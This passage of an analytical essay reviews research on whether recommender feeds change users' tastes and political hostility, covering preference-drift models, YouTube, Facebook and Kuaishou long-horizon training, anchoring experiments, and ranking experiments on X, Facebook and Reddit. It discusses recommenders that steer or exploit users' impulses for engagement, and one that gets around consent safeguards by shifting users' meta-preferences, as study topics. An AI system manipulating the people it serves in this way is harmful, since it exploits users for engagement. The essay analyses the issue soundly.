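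Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a simple mathematical version. They represent a user's tastes and each item as arrows of length one, and the user's liking for an item is a number from −1 to 1 that depends on the angle between the arrows. After each recommendation, the user's arrow turns toward an item the user likes or away from one the user dislikes. If $a_0$ is the liking at the start and $\eta$ sets how strongly each showing affects the user, the liking $a_t$ after $t$ showings of the same item satisfies

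$$\frac{1}{a_t^2} - 1 = \frac{1}{(1+\eta)^{2t}}\left(\frac{1}{a_0^2} - 1\right)$$

If Ana barely likes an item, with $a_0 = 0.1$, and the effect is a modest $\eta = 0.1$, her liking reaches 0.74 after 25 showings and exceeds 0.99 after 50. Any item she likes even slightly would become her favorite if the feed kept showing it. In this model, a recommender can easily please users without any planning. Dean and Morgenstern therefore looked for a way to recommend items that leaves people's tastes roughly where they began, and found one that works if the available items are varied enough.

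Dean and Morgenstern mention evidence that users quickly tire of very similar recommendations. This boredom has the opposite effect, but their model leaves it out.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) studies a recommender built on the assumption that users' tastes are fixed, although its recommendations shift them. Under some conditions, it still learns what users want. The more it favors recommendations that have already done well over new ones, the more it can polarize its users.

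In such loops, the change in people is a side effect that training doesn't reward. This weakens the comparison with natural selection, because no process selects policies for the changes they cause.

### Turner's objection

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and that a trained system need not represent reward or aim at it. Evolution, for example, selected animals for spreading their genes, but animals don't try to spread their genes. Similarly, a feed that earns more clicks from partisan users need not have the goal of making users partisan.

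Turner's account is a good objection to saying that feeds "want" predictable users. It does not affect the result of the two-number test, where selection favored the shortcut even though the learners could not want anything. If anything, the account fits the blind-power view well, because both separate what a process selects for from what the resulting system pursues.

Turner's argument is a stronger objection to predicting a system's behavior from its incentives. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, because mathematicians have proved that it eventually finds the best policy. The proof requires the system to keep trying every action in every situation, and Turner points out that real systems don't do this. Trying everything is feasible with three sources and 30 steps, but a video app has millions of items and can't spend weeks showing people things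 they dislike to see whether that increases engagement later.

### Long-horizon training in real feeds

Training can reward influence in a real feed only if the resulting change in users raises engagement soon enough for training or testing to credit it. The system must also try the recommendations that cause the change often enough to detect the effect. Published descriptions of deployed systems give the most detail on the time limit.

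YouTube comes closest to what Russell described. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, replaced a hand-built scoring formula with a small model that estimates satisfaction over a longer period. YouTube launched it on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its short-video feed. For each video, it computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times \left(R_{\text{click}} - R_{\text{leave}}\right)$$

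Here $p_{\text{click}}$ and $p_{\text{leave}}$ are the chances that a user who looks at the video will click it or abandon the page. $R_{\text{click}}$ and $R_{\text{leave}}$ are the total future satisfaction the model predicts after each action.

Suppose 10% of people who look at a comedy clip click it and 5% leave, and clicking adds 6 points of later satisfaction compared with leaving. Clicks make up 0.67 of the clicks and exits combined, so the clip's score is 0.67 × 6, or 4. For the first episode of a series, 5% click and 5% leave, but clicking adds 20 points because many viewers come back for the next episode. The series scores 0.5 × 20, or 10, so it goes first.

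Suppose a video makes some viewers more interested in conspiracy theories, and they watch more over the next two days. The extra viewing raises the video's estimated future satisfaction, and the model doesn't need to represent conspiracy theories or changed minds for this to happen. In principle, this deployed system can therefore reward influence that it doesn't represent.

YouTube's system has limits that make large effects less likely, however. YouTube trains the model on the past few days of viewing, so training can't credit a video with a change that takes months. The A/B tests lasted roughly a week. The model has only about 10,000 parameters, and its inputs are other models' predictions, broad facts about users such as demographics, and the topics of videos. Its target is a measure of users' satisfaction with what they watched, not raw viewing time.

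The gains were also modest. The first version improved YouTube's main metric by 0.21%, and better modeling of how people move down a list added 0.66%. These gains may have nothing to do with changing anyone's tastes. They also fit Freitas-Groff's doubts about how much a system would gain by steering users.

Facebook used long-horizon training for notifications, which makes it easier to imagine a system steering its users. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that decides whether to send or drop each notification. The older system predicted whether people would click. The new one compares the expected long-run reward of sending with that of not sending, and incurs a small penalty for each notification it sends. It replaced the old system for certain types of notification and produced more activity. At first it did no better than the old system, but it improved and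 overtook it as Facebook retrained it every day on the results of its own decisions.

The researchers also built a tool to check whether a problem suits this kind of training. It looks for a feature of the user's situation that the system's actions can change and that predicts reward. The harmful path that Kasirzadeh and Evans describe has the same form, with users' tastes as the feature. In practice the tool might find something ordinary, such as how recently the user opened the app. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls Horizon the clearest public account of what such a system needs, which suggests that companies have published little about other systems.

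*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system for the main feeds of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The system trains on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. When the company tested it on 20% of the users of a live-streaming feed between July and October 2024, revenue rose by 38.64%. On the short-video feed, it increased watch time by 0.131% and the share of users who returned each week by 0.021%.

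The live-streaming result is the most suggestive of these. Becoming attached to a streamer may well give a viewer a new desire, and Kuaishou's training rewards recommendations that build such attachments. The test also ran for several months, which gave slow changes in taste more time to affect revenue. But the same revenue could come from matching people who were already likely to spend money with streamers they would like. The test measured revenue and not tastes, so its results fit either explanation.

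Even systems that aim to bring people back often optimize for short-term results. *SaFRO* (2026), a paper on Kuaishou's search engine, scores ranking methods with a simulator that predicts whether a user will return the next day, because no one can observe long-term retention from old records. But interest in longer periods is growing. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) cites at least eight earlier papers on training recommenders for retention or long-term value, and at least one large audio service already optimizes listening over months.

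### When the ranker is built like a language model

Recent rankers make it less safe to assume that a system doesn't represent its influence. X's ranker uses Grok's network design, and one of Meta's models ranks whole sequences of Reels.

Carroll and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict simulated users' next choices from their earlier ones. It learned enough about how recommendations change preferences to forecast the effects of a policy other than the one that produced its training data. A ranker trained on years of real histories might learn similar patterns, since earlier feeds may have changed the tastes of some people in the records. But if it only has to predict the next click, it gains nothing by using that knowledge to plan.

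A recommender that only copies a language model's design also differs from one built on a trained language model. The trained model has already learned a great deal about persuasion, habits and radicalization from a large part of the internet. Turner originally argued that systems early in reinforcement learning would be unlikely to have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He now accepts that language models may have such thoughts from the start.

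If a company trained such a model on months of engagement, it would be rewarding influence in a system that already had some information about how influence works. The system could then come to represent what it was doing to its users, so "power without awareness" would describe it poorly.

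## Whether feeds change what people want

Training can reward a feed for changing its users only if feeds do change people. The simulations can't show whether real feeds do this, because the researchers wrote the rules that made the simulated users change. Engagement records from real feeds can't show it on their own either, because a rise in viewing has at least three possible explanations.

Suppose Ana watched no videos about restoring old furniture in January and watches forty minutes of them a night in June. Perhaps she would always have enjoyed them and the feed found that out. Perhaps she watches because each clip cuts off just before the finished table appears, and she goes to bed at one in the morning annoyed with herself. Or five months of these videos may have given her an interest that she didn't have before. The operator's logs could look identical in each case, but Ana's answers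 and later behavior would probably differ:

| What the feed did | Ana's reaction in January to a good description of the videos | Her answer in June when asked if she wants them | What she does if the feed drops them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found a preference | Interested | Yes | Looks for them herself |
| Exploited an impulse | Not interested | No, or fewer | Mostly stops, perhaps with relief |
| Changed a preference | Not interested | Yes | Looks for them herself |

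A survey in June can show whether Ana was watching on an impulse she regrets. To tell whether the feed found a taste she already had or gave her a new one, a researcher also needs to have surveyed her in January, with a description good enough for her to judge videos she had never seen. These explanations can overlap, since a feed may find a mild interest, strengthen it, and then use it to keep her up late.

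### Learning about a film

The best evidence on how recommendations inform people comes from MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but doesn't show them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed more than 1,000 of its users for six months. For each user, they randomly divided the 750 films that the site would have recommended most strongly into three groups. The site recommended films only from the first group. The researchers surveyed users about how good they expected films in the first and second groups to be. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the surveys.

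Users watched 3.0% of the recommended films, compared with 1.4% of the films that only the surveys had brought to their attention and 1.2% of those in the untouched group. Drawing attention to a film therefore explains only a small part of the effect. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation also made them surer of its quality and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), a revised version of the paper, concludes that information matters more than exposure, particularly for less experienced viewers.

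This fits Freitas-Groff's distinction between preferences and information. Aridor and colleagues also found signs that watching one film teaches people about similar ones. A viewer who enjoys her first Korean thriller may watch five more, and her viewing history will look like a growing taste for the genre even if she would have liked all six from the start.

Feeds may inform people differently than MovieLens does. A MovieLens user reads about a film and then decides whether to spend two hours on it, while a short video starts playing before the viewer has formed any expectation. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a procedure for collecting people's expectations before they choose, designed to work on any platform with a recommender. On a feed, it could supply something like the missing record of what people expected beforehand.

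### When a predicted rating changes the answer

Expectations might also move toward a site's prediction for a worse reason. People's judgments tend to shift toward any number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) tested this in three laboratory experiments, reported in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*.

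In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Some first saw a message saying a recommender system expected them to rate it 4.5, and others saw the same message with 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The average ratings were 3.48 and 2.78, compared with 3.22 from people who saw no prediction. When the message described the system as in an early stage of development, the averages were closer, at 3.08 and 2.83, and the difference could easily be chance.

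In another experiment, 197 people each watched a show they hadn't seen before, with predicted ratings from a real recommender. The researchers raised some predictions by 1.5 points and lowered others by the same amount. The two groups' ratings ended up about half a point apart, roughly a sixth of the 3-point gap between the predictions. Showing accurate predictions had almost no effect compared with showing none. In the last experiment, 61 people rated jokes under distortions of several sizes, and their ratings shifted roughly linearly with the size of the distortion. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), presents the results as strong evidence that the predicted rating people see can alter their preference ratings.

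It is less clear whether the number changed how much they enjoyed the show. In the sitcom experiment, the prediction had about the same effect when people saw it after the episode as when they saw it before. A number shown afterward can't have changed how funny the episode seemed at the time. Adomavicius and his co-authors conclude that anchoring probably happens when people are deciding what rating to give. If so, a predicted rating changes what people report, and perhaps what they later remember, more than it changes their tastes.

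Anchoring also distorts the evidence researchers would use to detect a real change in preferences. People's ratings become training data, so a system can look accurate partly because users copied its predictions. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports that correcting such ratings afterwards works badly, probably because anchoring differs so much between users and items. Its laboratory tests suggest that designing the rating screen to prevent the bias works better. Most feeds don't display predicted ratings, but a high like count may have a similar effect.

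### Longer sessions and less happy users

Neither set of experiments looked for impulses that people regret. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill.

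Their model divides a user into an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and counts the thoughtful side's preferences as the real ones. Suppose Ana opens an app. After each video, there is a probability $q$ that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further videos give her nothing. But each video also has a probability $p$ of appealing to her impulsive side, in which case she watches the next one whether she wants to or not. If the two are independent, her average session contains

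$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

videos, where the first term counts those she wants and the second counts those she watches after she has had enough. Each wanted video is worth $v$ on average, and the time each video takes is worth $W$ to her elsewhere. Her average gain from opening the app is then

$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} - W\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the invented figures below, a wanted video is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1.

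| Version of the feed | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| More worthwhile videos | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| More compulsive videos | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 10 | 12 | 22 if she opens it | −2 |

An A/B test that measures session length would give the second and third versions the same score, although Ana gains 17 from one and 1 from the other. With the last version, she does better by never opening the app, so her use falls from 19 videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. Their explanation assumes that Ana can foresee her own lapses. If she can't, she may keep coming back, and the operator won't see a drop in use that would warn it of the problem.

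The platform in this model tries to make its users happy but fails because it mistakes what they do for what they want. The harm therefore doesn't require greed, which supports the view that nobody planned it, although a greedy company would have less reason to look for the mistake. Ana's preferences never change in the model, so a feed could keep millions of people up at night without changing what any of them want.

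### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for this gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each person, plus the ten newest from accounts that person followed, while a browser extension covered the screen. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

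Overall, readers slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). For political tweets, they preferred those in the chronological feed by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking also selected more partisan tweets and much angrier ones, with expressed anger 0.47 standard deviations higher. After reading the political tweets it chose, people felt somewhat worse about the other side. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, since Twitter wants people to come back, but readers felt more of every emotion the survey asked about, including happiness and anger.

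Twitter had found in its own tests that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the platform. We would expect both this extra time and the lower ratings for political tweets if the ranking exploits impulses, at least in politics. The Stanford finding about X's feed and users' stated values supports the same interpretation. But people may also say in surveys that they want calmer politics than they really do. For tweets in general, the small preference for the ranked feed suggests that it mostly shows people things they are willing to see.

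The researchers then simulated a feed that follows stated preferences. For each person, they reranked the roughly twenty tweets by whether the person had answered yes, indifferent or no, and kept the top ten. This version contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's ranking. But most of the hostility it removed was aimed at the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, so such a feed might leave people with a more one-sided view. Breaking ties in favor of tweets without such attacks greatly reduced the problem.

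The simulation used only twenty tweets per person, half of them already chosen for engagement, so it can't show what a whole platform run this way would look like. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The ranking also influences the chronological feed, because people follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them.

### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

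The audit captured people at one moment, so it can't show whether a feed changes anyone over time. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe an experiment that followed people for two months on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform has more than 400 million daily users, who typically spend about 1.8 hours a day on it. The experiment involved a campaign in which twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

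From April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but didn't guarantee one, and it stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the ordinary feed.

During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Their late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Their total use remained just under 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect.

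Only 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, so most of the increase must come from about one user in six. Luo and colleagues estimate that seeing a reminder raised these people's late-night use by 93% during the campaign. That percentage is relative to an average that includes many people who never open the app at night, so the increase relative to the recipients' own habits was probably much smaller, though still large for one video of under thirty seconds.

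Their explanation is that the campaign corrected a mistake in the recommender. Suppose the system underestimates how much Ben likes celebrity videos. It shows him few of them, so it collects little evidence that could prove it wrong. In their model, the system's estimate of Ben's taste moves from $m_0$ to

$$m = m_0 + \omega(\theta - m_0)$$

where $\theta$ is his true taste and $\omega$ is the weight that new evidence carries. The platform changes what it shows him only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold, because retraining and revising a feed have costs.

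In an example with invented numbers, Ben's true taste for a kind of video is 0.9, the system's estimate of it is 0.5, and the threshold for changing his feed is a shift of 0.1 in the estimate. Ordinary browsing has a weight of 0.1, so it moves the estimate to 0.54 and the feed stays the same. If his response to a celebrity's reminder has a weight of 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.70. The feed then starts showing him more videos of that kind, and keeps doing so after the campaign ends.

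The mix of videos in people's feeds changed for at least eight weeks, across most of the 38 categories the researchers tracked. Games gained 3.9% in share and books lost 2.4%. The length and breadth of the change are evidence against the rival explanation that the reminders affected viewers directly, because persuasion or novelty should have worn off soon after the campaign and mostly affected the reminder videos themselves. Categories that celebrity fans had tended to see before the campaign generally gained the most.

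The celebrities might also have worked as advertising for the kinds of videos their fans enjoy. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the system recommended from how often people played what it recommended. If the feed offers Ben ten anime videos and he plays three, his rate for anime is 30%. Advertising should have raised that rate most in categories close to celebrity entertainment. Instead, the rate rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. The system's recommendations, however, did shift toward related categories. Viewing of live streams, which a separate system handles, didn't change, which is evidence against a general increase in fondness for the app.

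These tests are good evidence that the recommender adapted. Another piece of evidence is weaker than Luo and colleagues suggest. They report that the feed's share of celebrity videos rose most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, where their theory predicts the most room for learning, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. They also acknowledge that they can't entirely rule out a stronger attachment to the platform.

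So the experiment mainly shows that the system became better informed. It can't show that users stayed the same, because the model assumes that Ben's taste is fixed and the researchers never asked anyone what they liked. Some people may have got used to staying up, which would explain why late-night use remained higher after the rise in total use had faded. Games may also have gained share partly because people who stay up late like watching them.

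The experiment also can't show whether users discovered something they wanted or gave in to an impulse they later regretted. Luo and colleagues describe the change as better matching between users and videos, but they measured only engagement and say that its effect on welfare remains an open question. A system that has learned what keeps Ben watching at three in the morning may predict his behavior more accurately without making him better off. In either case, the recommender turned a campaign for more sleep into more late-night viewing, and it didn't need to represent sleep or the campaign's purpose to do so.

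### Asking people which changes they want

A convincing test of whether feeds change preferences would randomly give people different feeds for several months, then offer everyone the same well-described choices outside the app, and repeat the offer a few months later. None of the experiments above did this. Even this test would have trouble separating changed preferences from new information, since the groups would have learned about different things. Lasting changes in whom X users follow raise the same problem, because people may keep following an account only because they now know it exists.

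In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) note that researchers use the word "preference" for several different things, including moods and beliefs about the world. They also point out that behavior and preferences affect each other. When a system influences the people it learns from, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to act in ways that raise its score.

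Measuring a shift in what people want would also not show whether the shift was bad. Ashton and Franklin object to penalties like the one Carroll and colleagues used, because people sometimes welcome a change that a recommender causes. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A feed that taught him to like them would help him, while a system that avoided changing his tastes would leave him with a dislike he doesn't want.

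They therefore want recommenders to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise but wish they enjoyed it. People also care about how their preferences change. Ana might be happy to become interested in politics by reading about it, but unhappy to learn that a company had caused her interest in order to sell advertisements.

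One proposal is for a system to predict how a recommendation would change a user and ask the user's permission before showing it, somewhat as film ratings warn audiences about what they will see. Another is to show users what the system has inferred about them. If it has inferred that Ana loves 1970s musicals, she could reply that she only watched them with her mother, and the system could treat those evenings as an exception.

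Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could get around these safeguards by changing people's meta-preferences. They expect this to be harder, since these tend to be more stable, but they don't know how much harder. When people are asked also matters. In January, Ana might refuse to become someone who spends her evenings on furniture, but in June she might be glad it happened, and it isn't obvious which answer should count.

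To warn users honestly and ask for their consent in advance, a feed would have to predict how its recommendations would affect them over time, which standard rankers don't do. An operator could use the same predictions to steer users.

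## Whether ranking changes hostility between political camps

Political hostility is easier to track than taste because researchers can ask the same question before and after changing someone's feed. People rate each party's supporters on a feeling thermometer, from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Some experiments report the change in affective polarization, the gap between the two ratings, while others report only the change in how people rate the other side.

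### The 2020 election studies

Around the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of outside academics ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. The academics took no pay and had the final say on the analysis plan, and Meta could not block publication.

In an experiment reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), people given chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil language on Facebook. Their hostility toward the other party did not measurably change. Another experiment, which reduced the number of reshared posts, also had no effect on political attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess. Removing political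 advertisements made no difference to polarization.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment closest to the popular worry about echo chambers. From September 24 to December 23, 2020, Facebook demoted all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a treated participant's politics, as judged by an internal classifier. Such sources supplied 36.2% of what treated participants saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning, and posts from the other side increased only modestly. The researchers surveyed 23,377 people and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

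The experiment is good evidence that seeing fewer posts from one's own side for three months doesn't make people much less hostile. It is weaker evidence about political posts, because Facebook showed so few of them that most of the posts it demoted were presumably not political. For the median user, political content made up 6.9% of what they saw, and 55% of that came from like-minded sources. Fewer than four of every 100 posts were therefore both political and like-minded, and cutting those by a third would remove only one or two.

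In 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and co-authors objected that the experiments overlapped with emergency ranking changes Meta had introduced around the election to limit misinformation and inflammatory posts. The control group therefore probably saw less of this content than Facebook users normally would.

The objection doesn't undermine the comparison within each study, because Meta assigned people at random and both groups lived through the same weeks. But it does limit what the comparison means. The chronological-feed experiment compared that feed with Facebook's emergency ranking, and the difference might have been larger against the ranking Facebook used the previous spring. The timing matters too, because Nyhan and colleagues measured attitudes only after the election, in November and December. They appropriately limit their conclusion to the 2020 campaign.

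### Half an hour on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and their co-authors had much tighter control over what people saw. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they built a video site that looked like YouTube and filled it with recommendations taken from YouTube. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

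In three of the experiments, participants saw a starting video and then chose what to watch next from four suggestions, for up to five videos. Some got three suggestions from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other side, while the rest got two from each. In the fourth experiment, the researchers fixed the sequence, so that the videos either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

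The slanted suggestions changed which videos people picked and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes, including affective polarization. The starting video did affect the attitudes of people with moderate views, which makes the null result more informative because it shows that the surveys could detect a change. But the two sets of suggestions differed by only one video in four, over a session of 15 to 30 minutes, so it would be surprising if they had made anyone more hostile to the other party.

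### Moving hostile posts up or down

None of these experiments sorted posts by hostility. A post from a like-minded friend might be a joke or a call for violence, and a chronological feed does not distinguish between the two. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of hostile posts directly, without X's cooperation, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

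A browser extension intercepted each participant's "For You" feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. These made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment began.

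In the summer of 2024, the extension left feeds alone for three days and then changed them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and exposure to them fell by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, and exposure rose by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

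The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party about two degrees warmer than their control group did. Those who had seen more rated it about two and a half degrees colder. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience on X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team, concerned about censorship, took care not to remove any posts.

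These are the clearest signs so far that ranking can both raise and lower hostility. Oddly, removing nearly all the hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding a few. Perhaps the first few hostile posts of the day have most of the effect, but chance is at least as likely an explanation, since both estimates are imprecise. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), also reports that participants felt angrier and sadder while scrolling through more hostile feeds, but these emotions had faded by the survey the next day. Nobody checked whether the change in warmth lasted any longer.

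The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political posts, a requirement that excluded about a quarter of the people screened. The experiment compared X's ranking with rankings that showed either more or less hostile content. It didn't include a chronological feed, so it can't show that X's ranking had made anyone more hostile than a chronological feed would have.

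### Five rankers on three platforms

The largest test of this kind is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers held a competition for ranking methods that might reduce polarization or inform people better, picked three entries and added two of their own. They then recruited people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and assigned each to one of the five methods or a control group. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and changed feeds on all three platforms at once.

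The methods worked as follows:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied expectations. One example the researchers gave their language model was Texas producing more solar energy than California.
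- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Across all five methods together, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. The index combines the thermometer ratings with questions about having friends in each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40.

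| Method | Polarization index (standard deviations) | Time on Facebook (minutes a day) | Time on X (minutes a day) | Reported experience (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | **−0.064** |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | −0.010 |
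| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | **−0.068** |

(Bold marks results that pass the usual 5% test for chance.)

All five methods moved polarization in the same direction, but this is less encouraging than it looks because they share one control group. If that group became slightly more hostile by chance, all five methods would seem to work. Three of the ten planned outcomes showed a clear effect. One false alarm among ten tests would not be surprising, and the polarization result is close enough to the significance threshold that it could be one. The thermometer change by itself is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

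The narrower gap also isn't quite what most people would mean by less hostility, because participants became cooler toward their own side by about as much as they became warmer toward the other. Stray and colleagues compared their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 that Piccardi's team found. But the 2.1 measures only warmth toward the other party, and by that measure the newer effect is probably less than half as large. Stray's team found no clear change in empathy for the other side or in support for political violence.

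People didn't enjoy the new feeds more, either. The surveys asked whether they had recently learned something useful or had a meaningful connection on each platform, and whether they had seen anything upsetting or bad for the world. Answers were slightly worse overall, mainly because of Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and the researchers suspect these displaced posts people valued. Add News also didn't improve people's knowledge of the news, which was its main purpose.

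### What the extra time on X implies

Stray and colleagues report that the new feeds reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X in the tracked browsers, so the increase there was about 11%, compared with a decrease of about 7% on Facebook.

The researchers present these figures as averages over all five methods, but the figures almost exactly match those for the two bridging methods alone. This is probably because the statistical model compares the control group only with the methods that started first. The separate results are safer to use. Four of the five methods increased time on X, two of them clearly, while Diverse Approval reduced it by about a sixth.

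A small team with no access to X's data found ranking changes that kept people on X longer, working only from the text of posts and with half a second to rank them. If X's ranking had already been the best possible for holding attention, any outside change should have reduced the time people spent there, as most of the methods did on Facebook. The team's gain was 11%, while Meta's best single ranking release for Reels raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. This suggests that X's ranking could have held much more attention than it did.

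This could happen in several ways. X ranks by a weighted sum of predicted responses, most of which are actions such as replying or liking rather than time spent reading. A ranker can do very well on replies and likes and still be mediocre at keeping people reading. X may also tune its feed mostly for phones. Companies often decide on changes after tests lasting a week or two, but people may take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a short test could reject a change that would have worked better later.

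Alternatively, people might have moved to X from Facebook and Reddit, which the extension had made less engaging. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who had barely used X before the experiment didn't use it more, even though they spent less time on the other two platforms. But regular users of several platforms could still have switched to X, and nobody changed X alone for long enough to test this.

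In a preprint by Piccardi's team, hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, and demoting them caused no statistically significant loss of activity. These results are informative, but less so than the team's summary suggests. The reshare rate was 0.46% in the demoted group and 0.74% in the control group. That difference would matter to any company if it were real, but the experiment was too small to tell whether it was.

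So the idea that companies must serve hostility to survive looks doubtful for X and somewhat more plausible for Facebook. This also affects the comparison with natural selection. If repeated testing never tries the alternatives or measures the wrong thing, it can keep hostile posts in a feed for years even when they aren't especially good at holding attention.

### Why small effects and null results can both be right

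| Experiment | People | Length of the change | What changed | Effect on hostility, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | Three months | A third less from like-minded sources | None found; larger than 0.12 standard deviations ruled out |
| *Short-term exposure* | 8,883 | 15–30 minutes | Slant of suggested videos | None found |
| Piccardi and colleagues, fewer hostile posts | 727 | Seven days | 91% less exposure | Other side 2.1 degrees warmer (0.2 to 4.1) |
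| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile posts | 529 | Seven days | 23% more exposure | Other side 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8) |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | About three to four months before the last survey | Five ranking methods | Gap 1.5 degrees narrower (0.1 wider to 3.0 narrower) |

These results are much closer than their headlines suggest. In Stray's sample, one standard deviation of the thermometer gap is about 35 degrees, so 0.12 standard deviations is roughly four degrees. The Facebook study was precise enough to confidently rule out a change of that size, but not one of two degrees. If cutting like-minded content had made people 1.5 degrees less polarized, the researchers would probably have reported, correctly, that they found no measurable effect.

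The experiments that found an effect on hostility also sorted posts by what they expressed or added posts chosen for their content, while those that found none mostly changed whose posts people saw or in what order. A chronological feed can have opposing effects, since on Facebook it brought more political content but less uncivil language. The 2023 experiment on X, which switched people between the ranked and chronological feeds, found no change in affective polarization either.

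The extension used in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge could change only what participants saw on a computer, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. A participant might have read ten minutes of altered posts on a computer and then an hour of ordinary ones on a phone. Effects measured this way are probably smaller than those of changing the whole feed.

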